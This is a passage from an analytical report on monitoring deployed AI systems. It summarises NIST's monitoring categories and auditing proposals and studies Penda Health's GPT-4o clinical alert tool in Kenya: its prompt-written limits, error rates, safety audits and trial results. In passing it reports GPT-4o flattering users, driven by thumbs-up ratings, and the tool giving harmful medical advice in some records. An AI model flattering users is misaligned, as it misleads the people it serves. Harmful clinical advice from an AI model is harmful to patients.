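Anyone writing one of these plans would have trouble finding an accepted set of measurements to put in it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found this in its review of AI monitoring, NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026. The review by Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in April and May 2025, which about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended, and on 87 papers. The researchers sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring. The examples here come from the earlier cases:

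| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Claude Code editing files with less research first |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Claude requests going to the wrong servers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and high quality? | GPT-4o flattering its users |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Automated accounts using Claude to produce spam |
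| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Waymo's cars passing school buses |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Chatbots weakening many users' judgement |

The monitoring plan that the AI Act requires for a hiring tool could touch on all six categories in the NIST review, whereas SB 53 is mainly about security and the most extreme large-scale impacts.

The lack of trusted standards for what to monitor, and how, was a repeated complaint among participants and in papers. One participant also said it was unclear what to do after monitoring finds an anomaly. In the functionality category, people mostly wanted better methods, but for compliance they were unsure what to measure. Measurements also depend heavily on how a system is used, which makes common tools hard to build. NIST's *New Report*, its summary of the review, lists how often to monitor as an open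 question.

Relatively few of the workshop comments concerned compliance, and the workshops took place before the EU published its code. But one of the EU's reasons for postponing its high-risk rules, the late arrival of standards, supports the finding.

Outside auditors could check some of what companies do in the meantime. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining periodic in-depth audits with reviews after major changes and continuous automated checks, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It also proposes giving auditors access to confidential information so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies' own accounts. An auditor could then establish whether the hiring tool's provider had followed its plan, but judging whether the plan measured the right things would be harder without an agreed standard.

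## Penda Health and monitoring of a single bounded task

Deciding what to measure is much easier when a general-purpose model does only one job. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses such a model to check clinicians' notes for mistakes during a patient's visit. The tool, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. Penda could write down much of what belongs in the record of a child with diarrhoea, whereas OpenAI had no complete list of what makes a good ChatGPT conversation.

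Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of Penda's patients and treat everything from coughs to chest pain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinical officers with and without AI Consult over 11 weeks. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

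### Limits written into a prompt

AI Consult runs whenever a clinician finishes a key part of the electronic record, such as the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications, and moves on. The software sends GPT-4o the record so far, and the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can reject the advice.

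In one case, a clinical officer prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea. A stool test had found no parasites and nothing else in the record called for the drug, so AI Consult showed red, and the officer removed the prescription.

The limits are sentences in the model's instructions, which summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of each alert colour. Penda adjusted them much as an airline adjusts its triggers. It made sure missing vital signs produced a red alert, but relaxed the limit for gaps in a patient's history because early versions interrupted clinicians too often.

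The result is an envelope for one task, a little like a driverless car's operational design domain. It is vaguer than a flight rule such as "landing flap by 500 ft" because the model has to interpret it, but a doctor can read it and dispute it.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use AI Consult. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The study covered 39,849 visits according to its summary, but the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579. The main results come from 1 March to 18 April 2025, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

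OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the records without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult, and scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The error rates below follow from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report:

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
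|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

When two raters reviewed the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than they would have by chance. But they didn't know which group a visit came from, so their inconsistency should have hidden some of the difference between the groups rather than created it.

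A more serious problem is that the raters were judging notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult typically wrote 600 characters per visit, while those without it wrote 490. A clinician who had always asked about fever but had only now begun to write down the answer would seem to have improved. This may be why history-taking errors fell the most, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall in inappropriate prescriptions.

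### Visits left in red

Penda's managers mainly tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check on at least one part of the visit came back red. When a clinician changes the record after an alert, AI Consult checks it again, and the colour usually improves. A visit left in red is therefore one where the clinician didn't see the alert, didn't read it or chose not to follow it.

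This measure works much like an exceedance rate. Penda defined it in advance, the software counts it at every visit, and managers can act on it. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran the same checks silently and stored the results, so Penda also knew how many visits would have ended in red without alerts, a comparison airlines rarely get.

At first, both groups left 35 to 40% of visits in red, which meant that the alerts were changing very little. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the system had become too slow because so many requests were reaching the model at once. Some clinicians also wrote up a visit only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

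Engineers made the tool faster, and managers coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Each clinician with AI Consult also received their own rate and its rank among their colleagues'. By the end of the study, the rate for clinicians with AI Consult had fallen to 20%, while the other group's was 40%. The share of their visits whose first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, so they seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The average doesn't show that the clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end.

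An airline would have kept the names from managers. Penda used them for coaching and praise, and this seems to have worked. But if clinicians needed a low rate to keep their jobs, the easiest way to get one would be to type whatever turns the alert green.

### The model as the measuring instrument

An aircraft's flap sensor measures the flap, but AI Consult relies only on GPT-4o's assessment of the clinician's note. A falling rate therefore means that GPT-4o rates clinicians' notes as acceptable more often. The rate would also fall if the model gave bad advice and every clinician followed it. Penda can use the rate to monitor clinicians, but it needs other evidence to monitor the model.

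One such check is to compare the final colours with the physicians' ratings:

| Final colour | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors | Errors in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

For diagnosis and treatment, red visits were about twice as likely as green ones to contain an error, but a third of green visits still had a treatment error. For tests, the colours did not help predict errors, and Penda would do better to leave tests out of its rate until the colours do.

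The model's advice can also be harmful. Penda audited 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that could be scored. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) then had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes.

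If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit of 99 cases would find none only about once in 3,000 attempts, so luck doesn't explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably had different ideas of what counts as harmful, which is a good reason for a company not to rely on its own audit alone.

Ordinary software could provide part of an independent check. In another of Penda's cases, a toddler's blood test showed anaemia but the clinician's diagnosis didn't mention it. AI Consult flagged the omission, but a simple rule that compares lab results with the list of diagnoses would have flagged it too. That rule would keep working if an update made GPT-4o worse. Penda had a system of such rules before it used language models. Together with other improvements, it raised compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but only for some common conditions. Keeping a few of those rules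 running in the background would show whether the model had begun to miss things.

### What happened to the patients

Penda phones its patients eight days after a visit, which gives it some of the outcome data that a chatbot company lacks. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not have it. Chance could easily explain that gap, and only 39% of patients answered the call.

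Patients' later behaviour can also mislead. Patients who raters judged had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicine they wanted. A clinic that tried to minimise visits to competitors could end up overprescribing, much as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings contributed to a more flattering model.

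Staff also filed 12 safety reports during the study. AI Consult's advice did not cause harm in any of them, but each group had one death that the alerts might have helped to prevent. One patient was treated by a clinician in the group that couldn't see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, seen early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear properly. Twelve reports are too few to establish that the tool is safe, but they show failures that rates would not explain.

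A randomised trial followed, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published its results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, and researchers phoned them after three and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which group each patient had been in, then decided which patients had had a treatment failure, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

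Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes this as a 23% decrease that wasn't statistically significant. A reader might not guess from that description that the AI group had slightly more failures before the adjustment.

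Reviewers of 2,000 records again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. But the trial found no clear improvement in how clinicians handled high blood pressure, malnutrition or antibiotics for fever. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which more than covered the model's cost of four cents.

The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, a halving of treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Penda reached about 15,000 patients by phone in the 11 weeks of the first study, so reaching 139,000 at that pace would take roughly two years. OpenAI would probably have replaced the model by then. Software updates create the same difficulty for counting deaths in driverless cars. Penda could still learn something by giving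 each new version to half its clinicians first and continuing to call patients.

### How much of the effect was coaching

In the first month of the 2025 study, before Penda began active coaching, AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The later reductions of 16% and 13% came after Penda had started coaching, made the tool faster and revised its instructions, so the study can't separate the effects of these changes. Since the clinicians without AI Consult received none of this coaching, some of the difference may come from the managers' attention.

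The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and the notes still improved, so coaching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Without coaching, however, clinicians often disregarded good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases, and the panel considered their decision justified in 28%.

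The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after the first study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some clinicians in its control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. If they had learned from it, the difference between the two groups would have been smaller.

### Good notes and healthy patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes mean better care, using a similar tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined the same patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both plans without being told which was which.

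These physicians saw almost no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. For 59 patients, academic doctors also rated the plans from the written records:

| Who rated the plans of the same 59 patients | Errors before AI feedback | Errors after AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, who read the records | 63% | 48% |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 93% | 90% |

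After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they missed about as many cases as before. The lab tests therefore did not settle the disagreement in the tool's favour. Yet for 95% of patients, the health workers reported that the tool had helped them give better care.

The academic doctors may have been right about some patients. They had more training, and most of the disagreement seems to have been over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, a condition whose effects can take years to appear. The 59 cases were also chosen for their extreme ratings. The tool, the health workers' training and the setting all differed from Penda's, so the study doesn't refute the results from Kenya. But it makes a 13% fall in treatment errors, measured from notes, look more like an upper estimate of what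 patients gained.

### Whether every use could have its own envelope

Penda's experience supports the hopeful argument that GPT-4o may not need an envelope covering everything it can do, because each deployment uses it for a particular purpose. Penda can write limits for its clinics, an employer for its hiring tool and a housing charity for its advice line, and each can find out what happened to the people it served. If enough deployers did this, the developer would have far less left to monitor.

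For organisations like these the argument is largely right, and field studies with outcome data show better than logs whether the tool helps anyone. But the work is considerable. Penda already had electronic records, a quality team and a call centre, and still needed several rounds of changes before clinicians acted on the alerts. It did this voluntarily, since Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit.

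A single task can also be too broad to monitor well. Primary care covers every part of the body, and Agweyu and colleagues consider it an open question which outcome should be used to judge a general-purpose tool there. Penda might learn more from narrower questions, such as how many children with anaemia had recovered three months later.

The argument fails for consumer chat. Suppose the mother of the child with diarrhoea asks ChatGPT instead of going to a clinic. She may not mention his temperature, nobody examines him, and nobody phones eight days later. Her next question might be about something unrelated, such as her landlord. Neither she nor OpenAI has stated what task the conversation should be judged on, and no one is responsible for finding out whether the boy got better. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* advises patients not to use public chatbots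 for diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care.

ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, falls somewhere in between. Its users are verified medical professionals, so OpenAI knows roughly what they want it for. Before the release, physicians reviewed 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). That review didn't cover patients, but doctors who use the product will often see the same patients again, so OpenAI could ask some hospitals to follow up a sample of those patients.

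OpenAI could do something similar for part of its consumer product by offering a separate service for health questions that collects the basic facts and, with permission, follows up a week later. But people would still ask about their health in the ordinary chat, often halfway through a conversation about something else.
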